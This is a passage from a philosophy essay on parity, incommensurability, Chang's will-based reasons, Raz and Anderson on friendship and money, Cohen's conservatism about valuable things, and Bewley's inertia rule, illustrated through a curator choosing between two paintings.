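Parity seems strange in this table because we are used to quantities such as length, where any difference greater than zero makes one thing longer. Chang thinks we have no good reason to assume values work the same way, since they have qualities as well as quantities. A bowl of lemon sorbet and a slice of apple pie give very different pleasures, so the difference between them is not zero. But they are in "the same neighbourhood" of pleasure overall, so the difference favours neither. A thimbleful of sorbet is outside that neighbourhood, and is worse than a generous slice of pie.

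Chang admits that these conditions are rough. Someone who believes in incomparability could agree that both desserts are delicious without agreeing that the difference in pleasure between them has a size but no direction. Still, her description fits some ordinary judgements well. Most people would say that Mozart and Michelangelo are both creative geniuses, and would find it odd to add that nothing can be said about how their creativity compares.

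Derek Parfit, who encouraged Chang to develop the idea when she was a graduate student, had a related idea called imprecise comparability. Achieving the goal of a lifetime does far more for a person's life than eating a gourmet meal, but it would be absurd to say it does 6.4 times as much. On Chang's reading, Parfit gives up the assumption that every such difference can be measured in units, but still assumes that one thing must be better than, worse than or equal to another, even if only imprecisely.

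Chang gives up both assumptions. She argues that what Parfit calls imprecise equality is not a kind of equality. If it were, a small pay rise in one of two imprecisely equal careers should make that career better than the other, and often it doesn't. If Parfit's followers accept this, their remaining disagreement with Chang may be largely about what to call the relation.

We could represent imprecision by giving each option a range of scores and counting one option as better only if its whole range lies above the other's, but this rule misses some improvements. On the admissible weights, E's scores run from 5.2 to 6.4 and R's from 5.8 to 7.4. The ranges overlap, which correctly suggests that neither is better. But suppose the conservator cleans E and its beauty rises from 7 to 7.5. Its scores now run from 5.4 to 6.8, which overlaps with E's old range, so the rule doesn't rank the cleaned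 E above the uncleaned E, although the cleaned E is better at every weight. Chang, in *Parity, interval value, and choice*, offers a mathematical proof that representing value by intervals is incompatible with parity.

### What parity changes for a replacement

If the paintings are incomparable, the curator's trustees might defend the score as a convention, arguing that the museum may as well go by the average rating because there is no fact about how the paintings compare overall. This defence fails if the paintings are on a par, because there is then a fact about how they compare, and the score misrepresents it by ranking R as better.

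If a trustee asks why the curator kept E and refused the painting with the higher score, she can also reply that the two are on a par, and support this by describing what each does well. She couldn't say the same about every old painting. A dull watercolour might be so much worse than R that no difference in style would put them on a par, just as Talentlessi is not on a par with Mozart.

Parity also means that an option can be better in one respect and not worse in any other without being better overall. Chang gives the example of a legal and a philosophical career that are on a par in every respect except salary, which is higher in the legal career. It doesn't follow that the legal career is better overall. Similarly, suppose two paintings are on a par in both beauty and importance, and the new one is in slightly better condition. Someone who went through a checklist would find no respect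 in which the old painting was better, but he would not have shown that the new one was better overall. It would be better overall if it were better in every respect, or better in one and exactly equal in the rest.

### Committing to an option

So far parity gives the curator two permissible choices and no reason to prefer either. Chang thinks the curator can create a reason herself. In *Hard Choices*, Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside the agent's will, from will-based reasons, which come from the agent's own commitment. When the given reasons for two careers are on a par, someone can commit to a feature of one of them, such as the financial security of the law. The security then counts as an additional reason, and they may have most reason overall to become a lawyer. Someone else with the same options may commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy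 and have most reason to become a philosopher.

The idea is more familiar in personal relationships. Chang, in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, imagines that Harry is $50 short of the price of a theatre ticket. You generally have no reason to pay for a stranger's ticket, but you may have one if he is your child or your friend. Chang thinks some of our special reasons in committed relationships come from the commitment itself. She contrasts this with promising, which triggers a general principle that already applies to us. A commitment, as she understands it, makes the other person's needs a special reason for us.

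Part of Chang's case for this view concerns freedom. If all our reasons came from outside us, being rational would only mean finding out what they were and conforming to them. If they all came from the will, as some followers of Kant hold, it would be hard to explain why nobody can will himself a reason to commit murder. Chang avoids both results by allowing the will to create reasons only within limits set by given reasons.

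A person can also drift, which means choosing an option without committing to any of its features, perhaps because it is the easiest or would please her parents. Chang regards drifting as rational too, and remarks that many law students are drifters.

### Whether a committed curator must keep E

Suppose the curator commits to the beauty of E. If Chang is right, the curator may then have most reason to keep E, in which case she ought to. This would turn her permission to keep E into a requirement, which parity alone could not do.

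But she could just as well have committed to R. A colleague who commits to R for its place in the history of art would have most reason to hang R, and neither curator would be making a mistake. So commitment doesn't support the claim that existing things deserve to stay. Being committed to something is also different from having had it for a long time. E may hang in the gallery because nobody has thought about it for forty years, which is closer to drifting. A defender of E who appeals to commitment has to say who is committed to it. Since Chang treats commitment as something a person does by her own will, a new curator would not inherit it.

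The requirement is also easy to escape. Chang says that someone can commit to building a life with George and undo the commitment a moment later if she finds that she can no longer put herself behind his needs. The curator could likewise drop her commitment to E and then hang R. She should keep E while she is committed, but the commitment doesn't require her to stay committed. What she does because of the commitment may give her reasons that outlast it. A person who marries George can owe him alimony after the divorce, and a curator who promises a donor that E will stay still has a reason to keep it after her commitment ends.

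Commitment also would not justify refusing every improvement. In the museum example, R is better than E once R's beauty rises above 5.75. Chang introduces will-based reasons for cases in which the given reasons are on a par, so the requirement to keep E would presumably end at 5.75, where the permission to keep it ends.

### Doubts about reasons we create

In *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, Chang grants that a power to create reasons by willing them seems mysterious. She considers explaining it by the norms of a practice, normative principles, human interests or values, and finds each explanation inadequate. She still believes we have the power, but a critic could take the failure of these explanations as evidence that we don't.

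Chang's appeal to commitment may also count the same thing twice, a complaint she herself makes against Raz. Raz says that wanting a pear can make it rational to choose the pear over a banana when the two are incomparable. Chang objects that if the want was relevant, it should have counted in the original comparison, and that if it wasn't, bringing it in changes the choice. Similarly, E's beauty was among the considerations that put the paintings on a par, and the committed curator now counts it again. Chang answers that one fact can be two reasons if it has two sources. This makes her view consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who doubts that the will is a source of reasons.

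It is also unclear what could guide the commitment. If the curator has a reason to commit to E rather than R, that reason should already have counted in E's favour, and the paintings may not have been on a par. If she has no such reason, her commitment looks as arbitrary as a coin flip, and it is puzzling that it should give her more reason to keep E than she had before. Chang would say that flipping a coin doesn't involve putting oneself behind anything, and that we make ourselves the particular people we are through our commitments. That may explain why commitments matter to us, but it is less clear that it explains how they create reasons.

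Raz's account is simpler in this respect because the clarinettist has good reasons to play music and can turn down the law without creating more. A critic of Chang's view of commitment could say the same about the curator. She would then still be permitted to keep E, but no longer required to.

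## Friendship and money: refusing to compare at all

The clarinettist compares law with music and finds that neither career is better. Some people offered money to give up a friend refuse to compare the money with the friendship at all. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, imagines that an eccentric billionaire offers her a million dollars to end her close friendship with Eve. Raz's example is an offer of a large sum to leave one's spouse for a month. Most people would turn such offers down and resent the suggestion that they might accept.

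Raz thought we can learn something about the goods themselves from this resentment. He argued that nobody could be a friend without believing that friendship and money are incommensurable. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability because, on this view, the incommensurability is part of what makes friendship the good it is.

In this debate, "money" stands for what Chang calls mere market goods, such as a new car or a luxury cruise. If the million dollars would pay for an operation to save the chooser's mother, the choice would be between a friendship and a life, which Raz's argument doesn't cover. Chang also sets parity aside here, so "incommensurable" and "incomparable" mean the same thing.

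### Why Raz thinks friends need this belief

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz starts from how friends must act and feel, and draws a conclusion about how friendship and money compare. We would normally expect to reason the other way, first settling whether and how the two compare and then working out how friends should act and feel. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A friend refuses to sell the friendship and is indignant at the suggestion that she would. Social conventions make these responses part of being a friend, so anyone who lacks them has some other kind of relationship.
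2. The responses symbolise a high regard for the friendship, and they can do so only if they rest on a belief about how friendship and money compare.
3. The belief can't be that the friendship is worse than the money or equally good, since neither would support a high regard for friendship in particular.
4. The belief can't be that the friendship is better, because then she should be willing to buy a friendship with money, and friends are not willing to do that either.
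5. So the belief must be that friendship and money are incommensurable, and nobody can be a friend without it.
6. For friends, therefore, friendship and money are incommensurable.

The first step applies only to direct exchanges. Many people take a better-paid job in a distant city, knowing they will lose a friend, and nobody is indignant. Similarly, people who would never accept a lump sum for exposure to a carcinogen do accept higher wages for work that exposes them to one. Raz explains that companionship is one ingredient of a life that also includes work, and that these ingredients can legitimately compete. Taking cash to give up a friend symbolises a lack of loyalty, while moving away for a job usually doesn't.

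The last step makes the conclusion depend on the person. Raz says that someone who cares more about money than friends makes no mistake, so long as he realises that he is incapable of having friends. He compares such people with those who neglect their musical abilities to pursue other goals, and whose lives are poorer in some ways and richer in others. This gives him another reason not to say that friendship is simply better than money. He thinks that if it were, we would have to condemn people who choose money as acting against reason, and that most of us, on reflection, don't.

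### Anderson: different kinds of valuing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion without making it relative to the person. On her view, to call something good is roughly to say that it is rational to value it, which means taking some favourable attitude towards it that stands up to reflection. These attitudes differ in kind as well as degree. Love for a mother and love for a friend, for example, are different ways of valuing somebody, not different amounts of one feeling. Anderson therefore thinks that the value of such goods gives them a status rather than a weight, so we have to give each its due instead of looking for the heaviest.

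Suppose someone can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks the daughter should ask what she owes each of them, and that asking which of the two goods has more value overall would not help. Anderson also holds that a comparison with no practical use is neither true nor false. She concludes that two goods are incommensurable if there is no good reason to compare their overall values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "indeterminacy" would be a more accurate term, since Anderson doesn't hold that the comparison is false.

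### Declining to compare and finding no winner

The clarinettist could imagine a salary large enough to make the legal career better, and the curator was no longer permitted to keep E once R's beauty passed 5.75. A friend who declines to compare has no such threshold. If the billionaire doubled his offer, she would probably be more insulted. If he drew up a table in which life with Eve scored 6 and life with the money scored 8, she wouldn't need to find a mistake in it to refuse, because on Anderson's view she had no good reason to compare the two.

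But Raz's argument doesn't quite describe this attitude. He says the friend believes the two goods are incommensurable. The clarinettist believes the same about her two careers, and she isn't indignant when a law firm offers her a job, so this belief alone doesn't explain the friend's indignation.

The legal theorist Richard Warner offers a version that fits the attitude better. According to Mather, in *Law-making and Incommensurability*, Warner thinks that some commitments exclude certain options from consideration, so we never compare those options with what we are committed to. A judge, for example, has a reason not to weigh an inadmissible confession even if she thinks it is strong evidence. Likewise, on this version, the friend needs a reason not to decide by how much Eve's friendship is worth in dollars, but doesn't need a view about the amount.

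### Chang's objections

Chang doubts that a friend must believe, as Raz claims, that friendship and money are incomparable. It is hard to see how judging Eve's friendship to be worth more than a dollar could disqualify someone from being her friend. If you had never wondered whether friendship and money are comparable and were asked now, your answer surely wouldn't determine whether all your past friendships were real. But if you were asked whether you would give up a friend for a dollar, your answer might well show that you don't know what a friend is.

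The belief is also a poor way to express high regard for friendship. Incommensurability is symmetrical, so it places friendship no higher than money. Chang suspects that the idea appeals to people because "incomparable" can also mean "vastly better than the others", as when we call a pianist's performance incomparable.

The remaining claim is that friends can't believe that friendship is better than money, because they would then be willing to buy friends. Raz described a ranking that avoids this result. Someone may think it best to avoid any direct exchange of friendship for money, second best to have the friendship, and third best to have the money. She would then neither buy nor sell friendship. Raz accepted that this ranking fits what friends do, but he denied that it represents their actual valuations, since most of them don't condemn people who choose money. Chang replies that choosing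 money is sometimes a mistake. A person who has the necessities of life but no friends or luxuries, and who is equally likely to get either, should pursue friends. Someone who already has many close relationships might be mistaken to choose friendship over money.

Friends may not be unwilling to buy friendship. At present we can buy only conditions that help friendship develop, so our reluctance may just reflect that friendship itself isn't for sale. Chang imagines a bargain in which God takes a person's yacht and changes the past so that she and someone else have a history as friends. A rich and lonely person would presumably accept, and it is hard to say that she shouldn't.

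Even if friends need to believe, as Raz holds, that friendship and money are incomparable, the belief might be false. In her introduction to the 1997 collection, Chang compares this with G. E. Moore's point that I can't coherently believe that a particular belief of mine is false, though it may be. Perhaps a friend can't judge that the two are comparable, although they are. Raz can answer that there is no truth about the matter apart from the viewpoints of people who do and don't take part in friendship. But then the two goods may be incommensurable for one person and comparable for another, which Chang calls "a mere shadow" of incomparability as usually understood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how much of a problem this is.

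Against Anderson, Chang argues that comparisons which seem pointless in the abstract usually have a use somewhere. The judge of a youth art contest, for example, may have to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti. The difference between status and weight doesn't make comparison incoherent either. A friendship is clearly better than a stick of bubble gum, even though no unit measures both, and we can say so without accepting that we should maximise anything.

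I think these replies are effective against the claim that friendship and money can't be compared, but they leave much of Anderson's view intact. Even if there is a truth about whether a mother's life is worth more than a friendship, a daughter might still do better to ask what she owes her mother and her friend.

### Emphatically better

Chang thinks Raz and Anderson have mistaken an unusual kind of betterness for incomparability. One good is emphatically better than another if it is better and would remain so no matter how much we improved the other by adding more of the same kind of thing. If her friendship with Eve is better than a million dollars, and would be better than any larger sum, it is emphatically better than the million.

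This doesn't mean every friendship is better than any amount of money. Chang describes a slightly awkward friendship with the local butcher, consisting of forced pleasantries over the counter. It is worth having, but she thinks a million dollars' worth of market goods would be intrinsically better.

On this account, the billionaire's table is wrong because it gives the wrong result, and a better table could fix it. Suppose that the friendship with Eve scores 10 and that every $100,000 scores 1. A million dollars then scores the same as the friendship, and any larger sum scores higher. But if *m* million dollars instead scores 9*m*/(*m* + 1), a million dollars scores 4.5 and 99 million scores 8.91. No sum ever reaches 9, so the friendship always scores higher. A single score can therefore represent emphatic betterness, provided that it doesn't rise with money at a constant rate.

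The choice between these accounts also affects what the friend should do. If the friendship is emphatically better, she has the ordinary reason to keep it, that it is the better option. On Raz's account, she must refuse the money if she is to be a friend, but reason doesn't require her to be one.

### Whether the refusal needs a comparison

Raz also argued against ranking friendship above money on the grounds that, if friendship were always superior, it would be wrong to pass up a chance to buy a friendship. Mather replies that this doesn't follow. We could hold that true friendship is always superior and still think people shouldn't try to buy it, because they would fail and widespread attempts would damage friendship as a social good.

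Mather also distinguishes two norms that Raz's argument tends to conflate. A norm that lets people give up money for friendship but never friendship for money reflects a ranking, but a norm against trading the two on a market in either direction need not reflect a ranking or incommensurability. We can't infer from a ban on selling kidneys, for example, how kidneys compare with cash. This distinction weakens Raz's argument, but it helps the person who refuses, since she can defend the second norm without settling how the goods compare.

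Many people would feel uneasy about taking the billionaire's money to snub the butcher forever, even if they agreed that the money was worth more than the friendship. In that case, their unease can't come from the friendship being worth more. A norm against selling one's friends would explain it, and so would Warner's idea that commitments exclude some options.

But comparison can explain more refusals than one might expect. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon uses friendship to argue against what he calls the teleological view of value, partly because betraying a friend is wrong even if it would lead to more friendships elsewhere.

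Hurka (2006), in *Value and Friendship*, replies that a friend's joys and sufferings have more value from one's own standpoint than those of strangers. On this view, someone can compare all the values involved and still refuse to betray her friend. But the extra value presumably justifies refusing only up to a point, since enough good to enough strangers could outweigh it.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an experiment by Jane Beattie and Sema Barlas (2001) on how people choose. Participants tended to choose things like friendship, which lose some of their value when people trade them, over both commodities and money. They found choices between such things and money the easiest of all. Beattie and Barlas concluded that people follow a rule here and don't calculate trade-offs. That fits a refusal to compare, but the choices would also be easy if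 people thought friendship was worth far more than money.

### A village hall and a craft

This is the strongest ground so far for refusing a replacement, because no improvement in the offer removes it. It is also the narrowest, since it covers only goods that consist partly of attitudes, such as a friend's loyalty, and mainly direct exchanges of those goods for things that money buys. It doesn't cover the curator's paintings, because comparing paintings is part of her job and she betrays nobody by asking which is better.

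Suppose volunteers run an old village hall, and the council proposes replacing it with a community centre that has a much larger budget. A yoga teacher who hires a room can compare the heating, the floor and the price. But the volunteers may feel they owe it to one another to keep their association going, and that anyone who would give it up for better heating never really belonged. If so, a grant that required the association to disband would be much like the billionaire's offer, and doubling it wouldn't make it more acceptable.

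But the volunteers may be loyal to the association, which could move into the new centre. Comparing the two buildings would then not be disloyal. A volunteer who wants to keep this particular hall because it is the one they have needs a different premise, about the value of existing things. If the council wants to close the hall to pay for sheltered housing, the case resembles moving away for a job, since the choice is between the hall and other things that matter to the village.

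Who decides also matters. On Raz's account, a council officer who takes no part in the association makes no mistake in comparing it with something else, so the volunteers' refusal doesn't commit her to refusing. Anderson's account does apply to her, since it concerns how anyone has reason to value the association. But it requires her to give the association its due, which might mean consulting the volunteers and finding them another room.

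A craft tradition may have a better claim to refuse comparison. A foundation might offer to pay for a college pottery course, with better kilns and more places, if potters who have always taught through apprenticeships give them up. The potters may regard the craft as something they hold in trust, and think that a master who bargained it away had not understood what he was taught. More money for the college wouldn't meet that objection. A customer could still reasonably prefer the college's bowls, and a potter could buy an electric kiln without betraying the craft, unless potters treat wood firing as essential to it.

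Anyone could avoid an unwelcome comparison by declaring that a thing is beyond price. Raz's appeal to social conventions helps test such claims, because one potter's strong feelings don't amount to a convention. We can ask whether the potters already treated bargaining away apprenticeship as forbidden before the foundation made its offer. If they first made the claim when they were offered money, it may only be a bargaining position.

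## Cohen's statue: keeping a thing although its replacement is better

A volunteer might want to keep the old village hall because it is the one the village has, while admitting that the new community centre would be better. She can't appeal to incommensurability, because she has conceded that one option is better. G. A. Cohen, a socialist political philosopher at Oxford, thought a refusal like hers could still be justified. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something more valuable would replace it.

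According to Michael Otsuka's *Editor's Preface* to a posthumous collection of Cohen's work, Cohen made this case in response to a proposal that his college, All Souls, accept outside funding. He remained adamantly opposed to the politics of the Conservative Party. His conservatism concerns valuable things, including customs and institutions as well as works of art.

### What is wrong with the exchange

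In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) quotes Cohen's example of a fine statue. Someone can make a somewhat better statue, but only by destroying the existing one, perhaps because there is only enough bronze for one. Cohen thinks that a person who happily makes this exchange mistreats the old statue, because he treats it as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". He cares only about the beauty in the statue, so a little more beauty elsewhere makes up for the statue's loss.

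This would be the right attitude to money but the wrong one to people. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) imagines that you pick up a ten-dollar bill a stranger dropped, and one of your own blows away and reaches the stranger. Neither of you has anything to regret. Nebel also recalls the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten children. However wonderful the new children are, Job has reason to regret losing the others. Cohen suggests that valuing a thing may be like loving a person in this respect.

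A thing can also matter to someone because of her relationship with it, as the hall might to a volunteer who met her husband there. Cohen discusses this kind of value separately, and the statue example doesn't rely on it. On his view, a new curator who feels nothing for an old statue still has reason to keep it, although she would not inherit her predecessor's commitment to it.

Cohen therefore supplies the premise missing from the curator's defence, a reason to favour the existing painting E over its rival R. In his view, there is reason to keep E because it is a valuable thing that already exists, which is not yet true of R.

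### How much better the replacement must be

Cohen's bias has limits. He thinks we devalue what we have if we keep it only until something slightly better comes along, but he accepts that a big enough gain can justify replacing it. Ralf Bader expresses this as a formula in his review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the collection that Otsuka edited. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing has because of the bias. We should replace it only if

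*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*).

Suppose the old statue is worth 10 and the bias adds 3. A new statue worth 12 isn't enough of an improvement, since the gain is only 2, but one worth 14 is.

Bader points out that a bias of this kind presupposes comparison. If a large gain can outweigh the reason to keep the statue and a small one can't, we must be able to weigh the gain against that reason. So Cohen can't refuse to compare them, as the friend did when she refused to consider how many dollars her friendship was worth. He must think that some gains are too small to justify replacing the statue and others are large enough, though he doesn't need an exact number for Δ.

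Cohen's view is therefore compatible with scoring. Someone could give the existing thing three extra points and choose whichever option had the higher total. The only odd feature is that a statue's total would depend on whether it had already been made.

The two grounds for keeping E give different results as the replacement improves:

| How R compares with E | Incommensurability alone | Cohen's bias alone |
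|---|---|---|
| Equally good | Doesn't apply, though either choice is permissible because they tie | Keep E |
| Incommensurable | May keep E or replace it | A reason to keep E, which may not settle the choice |
| Slightly better | No grounds for keeping E | Keep E if the gain is no greater than Δ |
| Much better | No grounds for keeping E | Replace E, with some reason for regret |

In the last row, the curator still has a reason to keep E, but the gain outweighs it. This explains why someone might regret losing a fine statue even though she was right to replace it. The other rows show that Cohen's bias can require her to refuse a definitely better alternative, so it goes further than a rule of keeping what is in place unless the alternative is definitely better.

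### If the replacement had come first

Suppose the museum had bought R first and was now being offered E. If the paintings are incommensurable, the curator may still choose either.

On Cohen's view, which statue a city should have depends on which one it already has. If the statues are worth 10 and 12, with a bias of 3 for whichever exists, a city that has the lesser statue should keep it, by 13 to 12, and a city that has the better statue should keep that, by 15 to 10. Cohen accepted that conservatism is "an expensive taste", since conservatives give up value to avoid giving up things that have value.

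It may seem arbitrary for history to decide which statue we should keep, but Cohen can say that the starting point matters because it determines which valuable thing we would have to destroy. That reason doesn't apply to driving on the left, which isn't valuable for its own sake and isn't mistreated if we switch. In his 2015 paper, Nebel imagines that a genie offers to switch Britain to driving on the right, at no cost and with no accidents. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left just because people drive there now.

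*Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* (Sass, 2021) gives an example that makes this more plausible. A town could demolish its cathedral to build a theme park, which would bring in money and give the children something to do. We might think the town should keep the cathedral. Now suppose the town has no cathedral and must choose between building one and building the theme park. We might then favour the theme park, even if the new cathedral would have the same historical significance as the old one by the time the park could open. Sass represents such judgements by giving separate weights to reasons for preserving things and reasons for creating them. If the reason to preserve the cathedral has a weight of 98, the reason to create it 90, and the reason to create the park 95, the town should keep an existing cathedral but not build a new one.

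Bader objects that the new statue, worth 12, gains its own extra weight of 3 once it exists. Before the exchange, the city stands to lose 13 and gain 12, so the exchange looks bad. Afterwards, it has lost 13 and gained 15, and should apparently be pleased. If the city counts the new statue's extra weight in advance, the two extra weights cancel and it should always choose the better statue. Cohen could refuse to count a weight that depends on the city's own choice, but this wouldn't explain why the city should change its mind afterwards.

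A third statue makes the problem worse. Suppose the city has the statue worth 10 and could replace it with one worth 12 or one worth 14. It should choose the one worth 14, because 12 isn't enough of an improvement. But if it builds the one worth 12 by mistake, it should keep that one, because 14 is only 2 more. Bader finds it strange that the mistake no longer needs correcting. This seems less strange with people, since a couple may have been unwise to have a child when they did and yet have no reason to want a different child. Cohen has to show, among other things, that statues are enough like children for the comparison to help.

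Bader also asks what the bias implies for bad things. If a good statue counts for more because it exists, perhaps an ugly one should count for less. An existing statue worth −10 would then count as −13, so replacing it with one worth −12 would seem to be an improvement. The new statue would in turn count as −15, so replacing it with one worth −14 would seem to be another, and the city could continue in this way with worse and worse statues. Cohen can avoid this result by limiting the bias to things of positive value, but Bader thinks he needs to explain the limit.

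### Pleasures, sandcastles and things already lost

Nebel agrees that we shouldn't care about valuable things only for the sake of their value, but he doubts that this justifies Cohen's principle. He imagines owning one of Princess Diana's dresses and losing it while acquiring another of hers that is valuable in the same way and to the same degree. Someone could care about both dresses for their own sake and still not mind the exchange, so Cohen needs to explain why caring about a thing involves refusing to exchange it.

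Some valuable things don't seem to deserve preservation. A pleasant sensation is good apart from anything it leads to, but if you could replace it with a slightly more pleasant one, you should. Similarly, we may be sorry to see a sandcastle go but have no reason to make it last forever. Cohen says it is in the nature of bonfires and shooting stars to end. Perhaps, then, preserving a sandcastle would spoil what is good about it. Nebel replies that if this is why we let it go, we seem to be concerned with its value and not with the sandcastle, which is the attitude Cohen criticises.

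Nebel's other main objection concerns things we have already replaced. He imagines that All Souls admits undergraduates, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label, and that the college could then reverse all these changes. Cohen would surely want to reverse them. But if the new college has any value, his principle supports keeping it, since it is now the existing thing, and gives no reason to bring back the old one.

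Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, points out that this example isn't a fair test, because the record label is presumably worth less than the old college. A fair test would replace the old college with a new one that is just as good. Quigley reports that Cohen accepted that his principle favours the new college in that case, and regarded this as a shortcoming. If the curator replaces E with an equally good painting on Monday and can undo the exchange on Tuesday, Cohen's principle favours keeping E before the exchange but keeping the replacement afterwards.

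To solve this, Quigley bases conservatism on attachment. People are still attached to E on Tuesday and have hardly looked at the new painting, so they have reason to want E back, although this reason will fade as their attachment does. But on this account, conservatism no longer protects a statue that nobody cares about. Nebel prefers to say that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that we have reason to preserve them because their continued existence is good *for them*. This is easy to accept for people, and perhaps for ecosystems, but it is less clear that melting a statue could be bad for the statue.

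These objections leave fewer cases in which Cohen's bias is plausible. It fits the statue and the village hall better than things we value only for the experiences they give us or the work they let us do. Sass remarks that we would worry about an executive who got too emotional about losing an old office when the new one was better.

### Whether its history makes the statue better

Consequentialists of the kind Cohen opposed, who think we should always create as much value as possible, can try to explain his examples without accepting his view. As Sass presents their reply, a thing's history can add to its value. The pen that Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation is plausibly more valuable for its own sake than an identical pen. Likewise, a statue that has stood in a square for three centuries may be more valuable than a new one by a better sculptor. If so, the city should keep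 the old statue because it is better, and the example doesn't show that we should ever keep a thing when replacing it would create more value.

This reply is attractive because it explains why age matters and why the reason to keep old things is limited. It also gives defenders of scores a reason to check that the score properly counts the existing thing's history. In the museum example, E has 4 for historical importance and would need more than about 7.7 to be better than R at every admissible weight. A curator who had overlooked an important episode in E's past might find that E deserved such a rating, and she would then have the ordinary reason to keep it.

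But Cohen's principle also covers a fine statue that the sculptor finished last week, which has almost no history. If it would be wrong to melt that statue to make a slightly better one, its history can't explain why. People's judgements about such cases may not support Cohen, though. Sass mentions an artist who destroys one painting while creating a better one, and few of us would accuse the artist of mistreating the first.

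Examples such as the cathedral are harder for the consequentialist, because the future cathedral would have the same history by the relevant time. Sass suggests that we owe respect to the cultural heritage we already have, and that demolishing the cathedral would show disrespect in a way that declining to build one would not. The consequentialist could reject these judgements or say that existence itself adds value. Sass thinks the second reply would be odd, because merely having existed seems to add nothing to the value of a cinema or a state of happiness.

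O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that Cohen's own examples don't favour his principle over rival theories of value, and offers a different example. As Quigley describes it, we compare two possible histories of the universe. In one, a valuable thing has always existed and ceases to exist at a certain moment. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. The thing exists for equally long in both, but only the first history includes its destruction. If we think the second history is better, that judgement supports Cohen. Quigley finds it hard to believe that such an abstract preference explains the strength of our ordinary loyalty to what we have. This seems right, since few people who want to save a village hall would be moved by the comparison.

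### Combining Cohen's bias with incommensurability

Incommensurability alone can't explain why anyone should refuse a better replacement, or favour E over an incommensurable rival just because E is already on the wall. Anyone who thinks we should do either needs a further reason, and Cohen's bias is one candidate. But that bias doesn't explain why the clarinettist was free to choose either career before she had started one.

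Someone can accept both, but Bader's formula then needs adjusting. If E and R are incommensurable, there is no single difference *y* − *x* to compare with Δ. The natural adjustment is to add Δ to E's score at each admissible weight and check whether either one is then ahead at every weight. With R's original ratings of 5 for beauty and 9 for importance, R leads by 2.2 at a weight of 0.4, and E leads by 0.6 at a weight of 0.8.

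If the bias is worth half a point, R still leads at a weight of 0.4, so neither option wins at every weight and the curator may still choose either. The bias works like the small pay rise in Raz's example. A slight reason to keep E would settle the choice between two equally good paintings, but it needn't settle the choice between two incommensurable ones.

The half-point bias lets her keep E until R's beauty rises above about 6.4, rather than 5.75, although R is better than E for the last part of that range.

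The bias would have to be greater than 2.2 to turn the permission into a requirement. If it were 3, she would have to keep E until R's beauty reached 7, and could still refuse R until its beauty reached 9.5. She could then turn down a painting rated 9 for both beauty and importance in favour of one rated 7 and 4. Few people would accept a bias that strong for an ordinary painting.

How strong the bias must be also depends on which painting is already hanging. If it were R, any bias greater than 0.6 would require the curator to keep it, because E never leads R by more than 0.6.

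## A series of trades: whether keeping what one has is a sound default

If the paintings are incommensurable and the curator doesn't share Cohen's bias, she may keep E or hang R. She might still want a policy for such cases, especially if dealers keep making her offers. An obvious one, the keeping rule, is to keep what is in place unless the alternative is definitely better.

Economists have defended this rule by arguing that someone who follows it can't trade her way into a worse position. As Nebel points out, this is very different from Cohen's claim that existing things deserve to stay, because it appeals to the good effects of a policy. We therefore need to ask whether those effects are good, and whether other policies have them too.

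### Inertia in economics

The rule entered economics through Truman Bewley's 1986 discussion paper *Knightian Decision Theory*. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk from uncertainty. As Bewley explains, we face risk when we know the probabilities of the outcomes, and uncertainty when we don't. Standard theory requires a person to rank every pair of options, even under uncertainty. Bewley dropped this requirement and added an "inertia assumption", under which a person gives up the status quo only for an alternative she prefers.

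Suppose the museum is considering a café that would make £30,000 a year if a planned railway station opened nearby and lose £20,000 a year otherwise. If the chance of the station is *p*, the expected profit in thousands of pounds is 30*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 50*p* − 20. The director can only say that *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, so the expected result is anywhere from a loss of £5,000 to a profit of £15,000. She makes a change only if it is better at every probability in her range, so she doesn't open the café. If the museum already had the café, she would keep it open, because closing it wouldn't meet that test either.

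For the paintings, admissible weights take the place of probabilities. As before, *w* is the weight on beauty. Let *b* and *h* be a painting's ratings for beauty and historical importance. The curator should replace E with X if and only if

*w*(*b*<sub>X</sub> − *b*<sub>E</sub>) + (1 − *w*)(*h*<sub>X</sub> − *h*<sub>E</sub>) > 0 for every admissible *w*.

*Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) also gives Bewley's condition in this "if and only if" form. Without the "if" part, someone could follow the rule by never changing anything.

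The left-hand side changes at a constant rate as *w* increases, so we only need to check the lowest and highest admissible weights, 0.4 and 0.8. R scores higher than E at 0.4 and lower at 0.8, so the curator keeps E.

The condition also implies two rates for trading beauty against importance. To give up a point of beauty, the curator must get more than 4 points of importance, since otherwise she would not gain at a weight of 0.8. To gain a point of beauty, she will give up less than two-thirds of a point of importance, since otherwise she would not gain at a weight of 0.4. R has 2 points less beauty than E and 5 points more importance, which is 2.5 points of importance for each point of beauty. This is less than 4, so she would not give up E for R, and more than two-thirds, so she would not give up R for E.

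*Twofold Multiprior Preferences and Failures of Contingent Reasoning* (2020) describes people who follow a stricter version of the rule, preferring one option to another only if its worst case is better than the other's best case. Such preferences can account for some choices that Bewley's model can't, but the rule seems too cautious as advice. Comparing whole ranges of scores can miss improvements, as we have seen, so the curator would have to refuse even a free cleaning that raised E's beauty to 7.5.

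If two paintings are both definitely better than E, the curator should replace E, but the keeping rule doesn't determine which one she should choose. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, proposed a theory that allows for such a bias and includes standard choice theory as a special case. In models of this kind, what a person already has rules out some options, and she chooses among the rest as the standard theory would predict. A score could therefore still help the curator choose between two improvements, even though it couldn't justify replacing E.

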